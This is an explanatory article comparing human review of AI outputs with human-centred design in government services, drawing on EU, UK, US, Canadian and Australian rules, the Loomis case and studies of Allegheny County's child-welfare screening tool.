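# Human-in-the-loop versus human-centred design in government AI systems

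## How does checking AI outputs differ from designing a service around people?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, flag claims that may be fraudulent and draft official documents. Some of these systems are large language models like those behind chatbots. Many are older statistical models that turn a person's records into a score. All of them make mistakes, and when a benefits agency acts on one, a family can lose its rent money. An agency can involve people at two points to deal with these mistakes.

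In a *human-in-the-loop* system, a staff member checks what the AI has produced and approves, corrects or rejects it before it takes effect. In *human-centred design*, the agency bases the whole service on research with the people who use it or are affected by its decisions, tests it with them, and judges it by what happens to them. The agency can also use that research to decide whether to use AI at all.

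### An invented example: housing benefit

Suppose an agency pays housing benefit to 10,000 households. Each household reports its income, and an AI system compares the report with payroll records and flags claims where the reported income looks wrong.

One claimant is a cleaner whose employer pays her 1,000 euros every four weeks. That makes 13 paydays a year, so her average monthly income is about 1,083 euros. The agency's rules use the monthly average, which she reports correctly. But one calendar month contains two of her paydays. The payroll record for that month shows 2,000 euros, so the system wrongly flags her claim as suspect.

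With a human in the loop, a reviewer opens the case, looks at the dates of the two payments and clears it. A design team would want to know why the case was flagged. It might learn from claimants that the form has a single box for "monthly income" and no place to enter how often the employer pays. Some people work out the average, as the cleaner did, while others copy the figure from their payslip and unknowingly under-report by 83 euros a month. The team could add a question about paydays, or fill in the income from payroll records and ask the household to confirm it. The system may then have much less to flag, and the agency can ask whether it needs flags at all.

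If 600 of the 10,000 households are paid every four weeks and report it correctly, this calendar quirk produces 600 wrongful flags a year. Perfect reviewers would clear all 600, but another 600 would appear the next year. A better form does little, however, about a claimant who deliberately leaves out a second job, so the agency may still want to flag such cases and have someone check them.

### In, on and over the loop

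*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three separate fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to provide input that helps train the model. An official who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these. Someone who labels old benefit claims as honest or fraudulent to train a model is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but never sees the cleaner's case.

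In writing about government, the usual meaning is narrower. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm delivers a particular prediction or decision. His example is a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also concentrates on the stage when a person can still step in before the output takes effect, on the ground that oversight can matter most then. Under some laws, it also matters whether the reviewer has real authority, information and time.

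*Human on the loop* is a looser arrangement in which the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguishes in-the-loop weapons, which select targets and deliver force only on a human command, from on-the-loop weapons, which do so while an operator supervises and can override them. A housing benefit system with a human on the loop would suspend payments automatically while an official watched the overall pattern and stepped in if something looked odd, so the cleaner's money could stop before anybody had looked at her case.

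*Human over the loop* has no settled meaning. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from PDPC, Singapore's privacy regulator, uses it as another name for on the loop, a supervisory role in which the person can take over when the model meets unexpected events. DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* uses it more broadly, to mean the governance of a system as a whole. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use a different third term, "human in command". The online text *Human Agency and Oversight* defines this as the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. A design team asks similar questions, but the definition doesn't require anyone to put them to the public, so an agency's senior managers could be "in command" without ever meeting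 a claimant.

Since the labels vary so much, it is safer to look at what a policy makes people do. The Singapore framework suggests choosing the degree of human involvement by the probability and severity of harm. It describes the ride-hailing company Grab, which makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and leaves people out of the loop because nobody could review that many and a poor match does little damage. The housing-benefit agency is near the other end of the scale, because its flags are few enough for people to read and a bad one does serious harm. The EDPS discusses a very similar case, recommending that a welfare system hand over to a human operator when income records conflict with declared income. It also warns against assuming that a system will do this unless somebody has built it to.

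### Rules and discretion

Both approaches stem from a problem that public agencies had long before AI. Caseworkers, the officials who handle individual people's cases, have discretion to decide how a general policy applies to each person. Green contrasts this discretion with rule-based decision-making. Rules have clear definitions and fixed consequences, which make decisions consistent and predictable. Discretion makes decisions flexible, so officials can respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

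An agency can't fully have both consistent rules and room for discretion. Suppose a rule suspends payment whenever a household's recorded income is a quarter higher than its reported income. The rule treats every household alike, but it also suspends payment to a cleaner who happens to have two paydays in one month. A caseworker with discretion could look at the dates and let her claim stand. But a colleague might decide the same facts differently, or be quicker to excuse people he finds sympathetic. If the agency limits discretion to prevent favouritism, caseworkers also lose the freedom to help the cleaner. Green, drawing on earlier scholarship, accepts that there is no objectively right balance between rules and discretion.

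Workload makes it harder to judge each case individually. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for caseworkers, police officers, teachers and others who apply policy to individuals. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which publishes his book on them, they are supposed to decide case by case, but the structure of their jobs makes this impossible, so they fall back on routines such as screening and rubber-stamping. An AI system pushes an agency further towards consistency because it applies the same procedure to every claim. A reviewer can restore some discretion after the system has run. A design team can reconsider the rule itself, and may find that the agency could write a better one or send certain kinds of cases straight to a caseworker.

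### What makes design human-centred

The standard definition of human-centred design comes from ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization confirmed as current in 2025. The standard describes it as a way of developing interactive systems that aims to make them more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying findings from ergonomics and usability research. The team studies the users and their setting, specifies what those users need, produces a design, evaluates it against those needs, and repeats these activities until the design meets them.

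ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because the standard also deals with effects on people other than users, though it acknowledges that many treat the two words as synonyms. The difference matters for a benefits agency. A reviewer who reads the flags uses the flagging system. The cleaner uses the service when she fills in the form, but she doesn't use the system that flags her. ISO tells designers to identify everyone a product can affect, directly or indirectly, but its principle about involving people throughout development mentions only users. An agency could therefore follow much of the standard by consulting only its own staff, and build a screen that is easy for them to use without involving the people whose rent payments it is used to stop.

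Design in government usually covers more than digital interfaces. In *Public design in the UK government*, Kattel and Richardson define design as including a human-centred focus, prototyping (trying out rough versions) and co-creation. They find these in work on digital interfaces, whole services and the testing of policy proposals. When a service makes decisions about people, human-centred design has to include those people, whether or not they count as its users.

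### Four points of comparison

The first difference is when people enter the process. By the time a reviewer sees the cleaner's claim, the agency has already chosen the system, the records it uses and the size of the discrepancy that triggers a flag. Human-centred design starts before those choices and continues after launch, since ISO includes feedback from everyday use in the method.

The two approaches also involve different people. A reviewer of AI outputs works for the agency. *Humans in the Loop*, from LOTI, the innovation body of London's councils, reports that councils are increasingly designating an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system. Human-centred design is supposed to involve affected people as well, but AI developers seldom do so. In the survey of AI practitioners in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% said that their system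 affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it. The groups they left out had no direct link to commercial interests, which should matter less in a public agency, but the figures are still a reason to ask an agency whom it talked to.

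The two approaches also differ in what people may change. A reviewer can override the system's recommendation in one case, but she can't normally change the form, the threshold or the decision to look for misreported income in the first place. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on AI in public space, argues that participation has to include influence over how an agency frames the problem, what its objectives are and what it will count as success, as well as comments on outputs. This is a strict demand rather than a finding, and a lot of work called design research would fail it, such as interviews about the wording of a letter that the agency has already decided to send.

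*What counts as success* differs between the two approaches, but they overlap. Green describes the reviewer's intended role as quality control, so the natural measure is how many of the system's mistakes reviewers catch. By that measure, clearing all 600 of the four-weekly-pay flags in a year is a perfect result. A human-centred evaluation would count those flags as a fault in the service, and would measure whether households received the right amount on time and how much effort and stress it took them to get it. However, the EDPS also looks beyond the number of errors corrected, calling oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. And ISO's measure, usability, is whether specified users reach their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, so a design can score well without making claimants better off if the specified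 users are the reviewers.

### Using both, and using the words loosely

An agency can do both. The housing-benefit agency could fix the form, keep a smaller flagging system for large unexplained gaps, and have a reviewer check each remaining flag before any payment stops. The reviewer is then part of the service, and the design team can study her work as it studies the claimants', including what she sees on the screen, how long she has, and whether she can telephone the household. Xu (2026) combines the two ideas in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, asking developers to create AI for and with people and to leave ultimate authority over it with humans.

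This overlap has helped blur the terms. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) summarises an influential definition by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in which human-centred AI augments people's abilities and ensures meaningful human oversight throughout a system's life. If oversight is part of the definition, any system with a reviewer can easily be called human-centred. *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (2026) has the subtitle "A Human-in-the-Loop Framework". *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) distinguishes the ideas more sharply. It describes human-centred AI as moving beyond the human in the loop to a system in which AI is subordinate, and human-centred design as the applied side of human-centred AI.

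New labels don't necessarily help. LOTI's *5 design hacks for AI-enabled public services* describes a scenario in which a system misreads keywords and flags a family, and the service contacts them. LOTI suggests that a "human in the lead" instead of a "human in the loop" might have prevented the contact. By "human in the lead" it means that a qualified person always makes the final decision, which is what many other writers mean by "human in the loop".

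The design team at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the country's benefits, has seen the same thing happen to the word "design". The department's *Public design evidence review* warns of "cargo cult" adoption, in which organisations copy the buzzwords and surface features of design without the rigour, and calls for shared definitions. When an agency describes an AI system as human-centred, it is worth asking whether anyone spoke to the people the system makes decisions about, and what the agency changed afterwards.

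## What do laws and government policies require?

Most laws on government AI require a person to be involved somewhere in the decision, but few require an agency to talk to the people it decides about. Green's 2022 survey of 41 documents shows how much the human role varies. The documents are 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about two controversial kinds of American risk-scoring tool. Green sorted them by the principle each one stresses.

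### "Solely", "discretion" and "meaningful"

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Laws or bills in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa follow the GDPR in banning such decisions by default, while those in Brazil and Uganda allow them but attach protections. Twelve of the documents in this group let people ask for a person to review an automated decision they have already received, so the cleaner in the housing-benefit example would be asking after her rent money had stopped.

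Green argues that the word "solely" makes these rules easy to avoid. In most high-stakes systems, an official already makes the final decision, so the restriction doesn't apply. An agency with a fully automated system can also avoid the rule, at least on a literal reading, by having someone click "approve".

Another fourteen documents emphasize the official's discretion. The 2021 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required federal agencies to include points for human intervention in any decision likely to have a high or very high impact, and to have a person make the final decision. The fourteen also include all ten documents about the American tools. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for instance, scores the likelihood that a child will be removed from home because of abuse or neglect, and the county stresses that supervisors have full discretion over which calls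 to investigate. Such rules guarantee that an official may disagree with the system, but they don't specify how carefully she must check its output before agreeing.

The remaining seven documents call for *meaningful* human input. Washington State, for example, allows its agencies to base high-impact decisions on facial recognition only with "meaningful human review". The EU's data protection authorities, in their guidance on the GDPR, say that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds that they share three requirements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the system's score. He doubts that reviewers can reliably meet these requirements.

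Under some of this guidance, decisions should also count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The agreement rate is a poor test on its own. If 95 of every 100 flags are correct, a careful reviewer will override about five, but so might a careless one who picks five at random. Green goes further, arguing that if officials trust a system so little that they expect a significant number of overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

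### The European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The last matters most for government, because a legislature can authorise automated benefit decisions as long as the law also contains suitable safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice has partly closed the loophole that Green describes. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, about a German credit-scoring company, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency whose reviewers nearly always follow a fraud score can't be confident that their sign-off takes its decisions outside Article 22.

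The GDPR's consultation requirement is weak. When an organisation has to assess the impact of high-risk data processing, Article 35 requires it to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives only "where appropriate", so an agency can decide that consultation isn't appropriate.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes into more detail about the reviewer. It places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the company that builds the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

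- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system or stop it.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule where lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate.

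The agency that uses the system has its own duty under Article 26 of the EU AI Act to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the meaningful involvement that Green found in earlier guidance, but "support" is vague. A reviewer with 80 cases a day may have authority and training but too little time to use them.

It is also unclear how an inspector would tell whether an agency complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has yet set clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use the systems, and that the duty to enable "awareness" of this bias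 will be hard to enforce. A provider might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough. Regulators have begun to give more detailed guidance, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has issued a guideline devoted to Article 14.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

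If a system is already on the market or in use when the duties start, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An agency that launches a flagging system in the autumn of 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it until that deadline without meeting Article 14. Organisations must already support staff in learning about AI, but under the amended wording they needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

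The EU AI Act comes closest to human-centred design in Article 27, which requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they deploy it. According to the recital that explains this duty, the assessment should identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they risk. The recital also suggests that agencies could involve representatives of those groups, but no article requires this, so an official can complete the assessment without consulting them.

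*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article for its limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards", and calls for active participation in the assessments. The July 2026 amendments mainly reduced the paperwork instead. Agencies can now reuse parts of a data-protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office must provide a template questionnaire, including through an automated tool. Article 27 has also been delayed until December 2027. In the housing-benefit example, an agency could complete the questionnaire without learning that its form has no box for how often people are paid.

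### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, calls it one of the most material departures from the EU GDPR since Brexit.

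The new law makes meaningful human involvement, previously a phrase in guidance, a statutory test. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the agency must, as safeguards, inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

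An agency normally may not fully automate such a decision if it uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. Exceptions apply where the person has given explicit consent, and to some decisions that the law requires or authorises on grounds of substantial public interest. The restriction would cover decisions about a disability benefit that depends on medical evidence, but generally not those about a housing benefit calculated from payroll data.

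These rules depend on the term "meaningful human involvement", which the Act leaves mostly undefined. It requires only that anyone deciding whether involvement was meaningful consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. It doesn't list what a reviewer must know or be able to do. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or don't involve meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping or to approve minimal review. On 31 March 2026, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on updated guidance.

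The test also gives agencies a reason to describe their reviews as meaningful, because the four safeguards no longer apply once a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful. If the agency can show that somebody properly considered the cleaner's flag, she can't use Article 22C to demand an explanation or a second look. She may still have an ordinary right to appeal against a benefit decision under other law. But she never sees the reviewer at work, so she has little means of disputing the agency's claim that the review was meaningful.

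The rules for the security services are weaker. For them, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would not count as entirely automated if an analyst could have stepped in but never did. The police have a test like the one for other public bodies. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

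Articles 22A to 22D give affected people rights once there is a decision about them, but do not require an agency to consult them before it introduces a system.

### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's directive bases the human role on a system's likely impact. The 2021 version required agencies to rate that impact on a four-level scale before a system went live, and allowed systems at the lower two levels to make decisions without direct human involvement. But Green found that none of the policies he surveyed, including Canada's, required agencies to test beforehand whether reviewers and the algorithm worked well together, or to seek public approval for using the algorithm.

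In the United States, the main federal instrument has been M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It required agencies to train the people who operate such systems and to provide human oversight suited to the use. Where appropriate, agencies also had to offer people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and to seek feedback from end users and the public. These requirements go further towards human-centred design than the British articles do, but senior officials could waive them for particular systems, and a memorandum from one administration is easier to replace than a statute.

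The first version of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, in force from September 2024, placed duties on agencies rather than on individual reviewers. It required agencies to name accountable officials and publish a statement about how they use AI. These duties help outsiders find out who is responsible, but they do not specify what a caseworker must be able to do when an AI system flags a case, or require anyone to ask claimants about these flags.

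### Rules that require user research

Governments have rules that call for research with the public, but they wrote them for digital services in general. The first point of the UK's Service Standard, which central government uses to assess its services, is that teams should understand users and their needs. Teams should also solve a whole problem for users and make the service work across online, telephone and other channels. The standard is government policy, not an Act of Parliament. A team may have to pass an assessment before its service can go live, but a claimant can't normally take an agency to court for interviewing too few people.

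In the United States, a 2018 statute, the 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act, requires federal agencies to design new public websites and digital services around user needs, using data about how people behave. Australia's Digital Service Standard, whose second version took effect for new services in July 2024, includes criteria called "Know your user" and "Do no harm". Like the British standard, it is government policy that agencies must follow.

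These rules clearly apply to the form that the cleaner fills in, but it is less certain that they apply to the system that flags her. A fraud model runs in the back office, often on payroll data from another department, and the public never uses it. A team could test the website thoroughly with claimants, pass its assessment and then send the completed claims to a model that claimants don't know exists. The British standard tells teams to solve a whole problem, which gives an assessor grounds to ask what happens after someone presses "submit", but it does not specifically require research on a risk threshold or on wrongful flags. An agency can therefore face one set of rules that requires research with the public but may cover only the website, and another that covers the AI decision but requires only a reviewer.

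### State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin criminal case shows how much a court may expect of human discretion. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing him with a group of similar people. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

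Loomis argued that the scores had denied him due process. He said that he couldn't check their accuracy, because the company Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, and that the scores described a group instead of him as an individual and took his gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It said Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record that appeared in the report, although he couldn't see how the tool weighted them. It also expected judges to use their discretion with each defendant, just as Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

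The court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may still use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of supervision. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who thinks a defendant is too dangerous to supervise in the community will usually send them to prison.

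The court also required written warnings with every score. Judges must be told, among other things, that the weighting is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial bias.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court then upheld Loomis's sentence, largely because it concluded that the trial judge had given the COMPAS score little or no weight. The judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may *consider* a score but may not *rely* on one.

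Green calls this reasoning circular. The court praised risk scores because they could lead to better sentences, but accepted this one because it had not changed the sentence. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show them to judges if they are not allowed to change any.

The charge fits the court's treatment of Loomis's own sentence very well but is less convincing against the general rule. The court said a score can't be "determinative" and that other factors must independently support the sentence, but those factors often support more than one outcome. For example, a judge might reasonably choose probation with or without electronic monitoring, and the ruling lets a score influence that choice. The ruling lacks a good way to tell when a score has had more influence than it should. In this case, the evidence was the judge's own account,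 given after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance to the case and its strengths and weaknesses. She added that the Supreme Court itself had not understood COMPAS. The court had refused a brief from Northpointe, and its members then repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked but received few answers. Green thinks the court should first have decided whether the tool was accurate and fair enough to put before a judge, and whether a score should be allowed to change anyone's sentence.

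## Why put a human reviewer in the process?

Policymakers who require human review usually appeal to rights and dignity, but Green found that they rarely cite evidence that reviewers protect either. Other arguments for review are more specific, and two American child protection agencies have let researchers measure what happens when staff can disagree with a risk score.

### Facts the system never received

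The most practical argument is that a reviewer can find out facts the system lacks, such as the dates of the cleaner's paydays. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives this as a reason to let people override algorithms, because the data may contain errors or a case may have unusual features that make the algorithm unreliable.

An agency could instead give the system the missing fact. That is the right answer for paydays, which are easy to record and matter in hundreds of cases. It works less well for a fact that comes up only once, or that somebody mentions by phone an hour before the decision.

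People with more information don't necessarily use it well. Green cites research in which algorithms made more accurate and consistent predictions than public servants, although he adds that many of the systems governments use have high error rates. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* found that simple decision trees with only a few cues could accurately model judges' bail decisions. If a judge considers only a few facts, the rest of the file adds little. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she has an important fact that the system lacks, and much less useful when she rereads the same records.

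### Justice in the particular case

Some people would want a human reviewer even if the system had every relevant fact. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces this view to Aristotle, who thought that about some things "it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms". German lawyers call the idea *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. A system that scores a claim generalises from earlier claims, and a reviewer can ask whether that generalisation ought to apply to this claimant. If she reported a change of income late because she was in hospital, the facts and the rule may both be clear, but someone still has to decide whether to excuse her.

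The bail research suggests that officials treat people less individually than this argument assumes. But a simple model could predict most of a judge's decisions and still miss the few involving exceptional circumstances, where individual judgement matters most. A more serious problem is that any discretion brings inconsistency. The argument also applies only where the law leaves room for judgement. A reviewer who must apply a fixed income limit can correct the arithmetic but can't make an exception.

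### Someone to answer for the decision

LOTI points out that people can answer for their mistakes in a way a language model can't. A reviewer can also give a claimant reasons and change the decision if those reasons turn out to be bad.

However, a reviewer may be able to explain her own reasoning but not the score. Staff at both child protection agencies discussed below saw a number from 1 to 20 with no explanation of why it was high or low. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Green warns that oversight policies let vendors and agencies push responsibility down to front-line staff, and LOTI asks who is liable when the reviewer fails. If an agency buys a poor system and gives a caseworker two minutes per case, disciplining the caseworker doesn't hold anyone accountable for those decisions.

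Residents in ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026), a public dialogue commissioned by the University of Cambridge, asked for a named person responsible for each AI application and an accessible way to challenge decisions. That person could be a senior manager who never reviews a case.

### What the public wants

The dialogue began with 95 Cambridgeshire residents, 26 of whom returned for its second phase. They wanted a choice in how they deal with public services, especially the option of human contact, and they wanted AI to support staff instead of replacing them. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions. Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, indignity and being treated as one of a group. LOTI suggests that residents may simply prefer human decisions,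 even if these are worse and cost more.

Governments should give such preferences some weight, but it isn't clear that a reviewer satisfies them. Someone who wants to talk to a person doesn't get to do so when an official checks her file without contacting her. The Cambridgeshire residents also said they already find it hard to reach council staff. If a council moves staff from answering telephones to checking AI outputs, residents will have fewer people to talk to, even though more people are involved in the process.

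### Cost and scarce staff

Human review is often the quickest safeguard to add. An agency can tell staff to check each flagged case before any payment is stopped, without redesigning the form or renegotiating a software contract. If the same staff already handle those cases, the extra cost may be small.

Careful review takes more staff time. If checking a flag takes 20 minutes, the 600 wrongful flags in the housing-benefit example would take 200 hours a year, which the agency could probably spare. An agency a hundred times larger would need 20,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time staff, to check its wrongful flags, plus more time to check the correct ones.

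If the agency can't hire enough reviewers, compulsory review creates a queue. The harm depends on whether people are paid while they wait. If someone already receiving payments keeps getting them until a reviewer reaches her case, the delay does her little harm. A new applicant who gets nothing until somebody approves her claim could lose her home. She might be better off with a system that approved straightforward claims automatically, even if it made some mistakes. A shortage of staff is therefore a good reason not to review every favourable decision, but a much weaker reason to let a system stop people's payments on its own.

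### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

American child protection agencies have the same shortage. They receive more than 4 million hotline calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and can't investigate them all. By 2021, 26 states had considered using predictive tools in child welfare, according to a survey that *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites.

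Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 child welfare calls a year. Since August 2016, its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool uses county records, such as a family's past contact with child welfare, the courts and mental health services. Its first version predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years of an investigation, and whether somebody would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Staff see one score for the family, from 1 (lowest risk) to 20.

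Before running the tool, a caseworker gathers information about the report and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then sees the score and makes the final decision. In the first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" label, but supervisors could still override it if they documented their reasons. State law requires an investigation of some serious allegations whatever the score, so the studies of staff decisions leave those out.

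### When the scores were wrong

For almost a year and a half after the launch, a technical fault fed the tool wrong information about some families, often by returning zeros from the county's databases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff noticed bad scores. Causing such errors deliberately for an experiment would have been unethical. The data covered 11,802 referrals, each a report about one or more children.

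Staff paid attention to the tool. Among families whose correct score qualified for the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after. But they didn't follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the label, and 57% of those that displayed it only because of the fault.

Staff were better at spotting scores that were too *low*. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underestimated families they investigated in this range went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

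When the displayed score was too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the top range. Even there, staff sent investigators to more than half of the families mistakenly labelled "mandatory". Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since the county investigated about 45% of all referrals in the sample. But the pattern is discouraging for a benefits agency, because a wrongful flag is an overestimate of risk.

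The staff had two advantages that may not last or exist elsewhere. They could open the underlying records, which still showed the correct history, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without it. Reviewers might therefore catch fewer errors as senior staff leave. Most of the errors were small, and they were measured against what the working tool would have displayed, which is itself only an estimate.

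### Racial disparities with and without staff

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what Allegheny staff decided between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that would have investigated every child scoring 15 or more. They first reported that staff had cut the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran the figures:

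| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff did much better than the tool would have alone, but the gap was almost the same as before the county had a tool. They prevented a disparity that would have appeared if the county had automated the decision, which the county says it never does. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* makes the related criticism that the tool complicated the decision and left call screeners to mitigate its bias.

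The hypothetical rule also selects more children of both races for investigation, about 59% in the corrected data compared with 47% for staff. This could account for some of the difference but probably not all of it, because a much stricter rule that selected only children with the "mandatory" label would still have left a gap of 11.7 points.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer or safer, because one group of children may be at greater risk. The accuracy figures don't settle this, because the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the corrected one. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

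Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in July 2021. Many thought the tool scored families with a long history with public services too high and took too little account of the current allegation. In one case the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family with several earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental health services. The caseworker recommended against investigating because the child was already in custody, so a visit would have achieved nothing.

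More recent research suggests less benefit from discretion. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined 79,725 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. After the launch, the gap fell by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among the highest-scoring referrals, most of which are investigated unless a supervisor objects.

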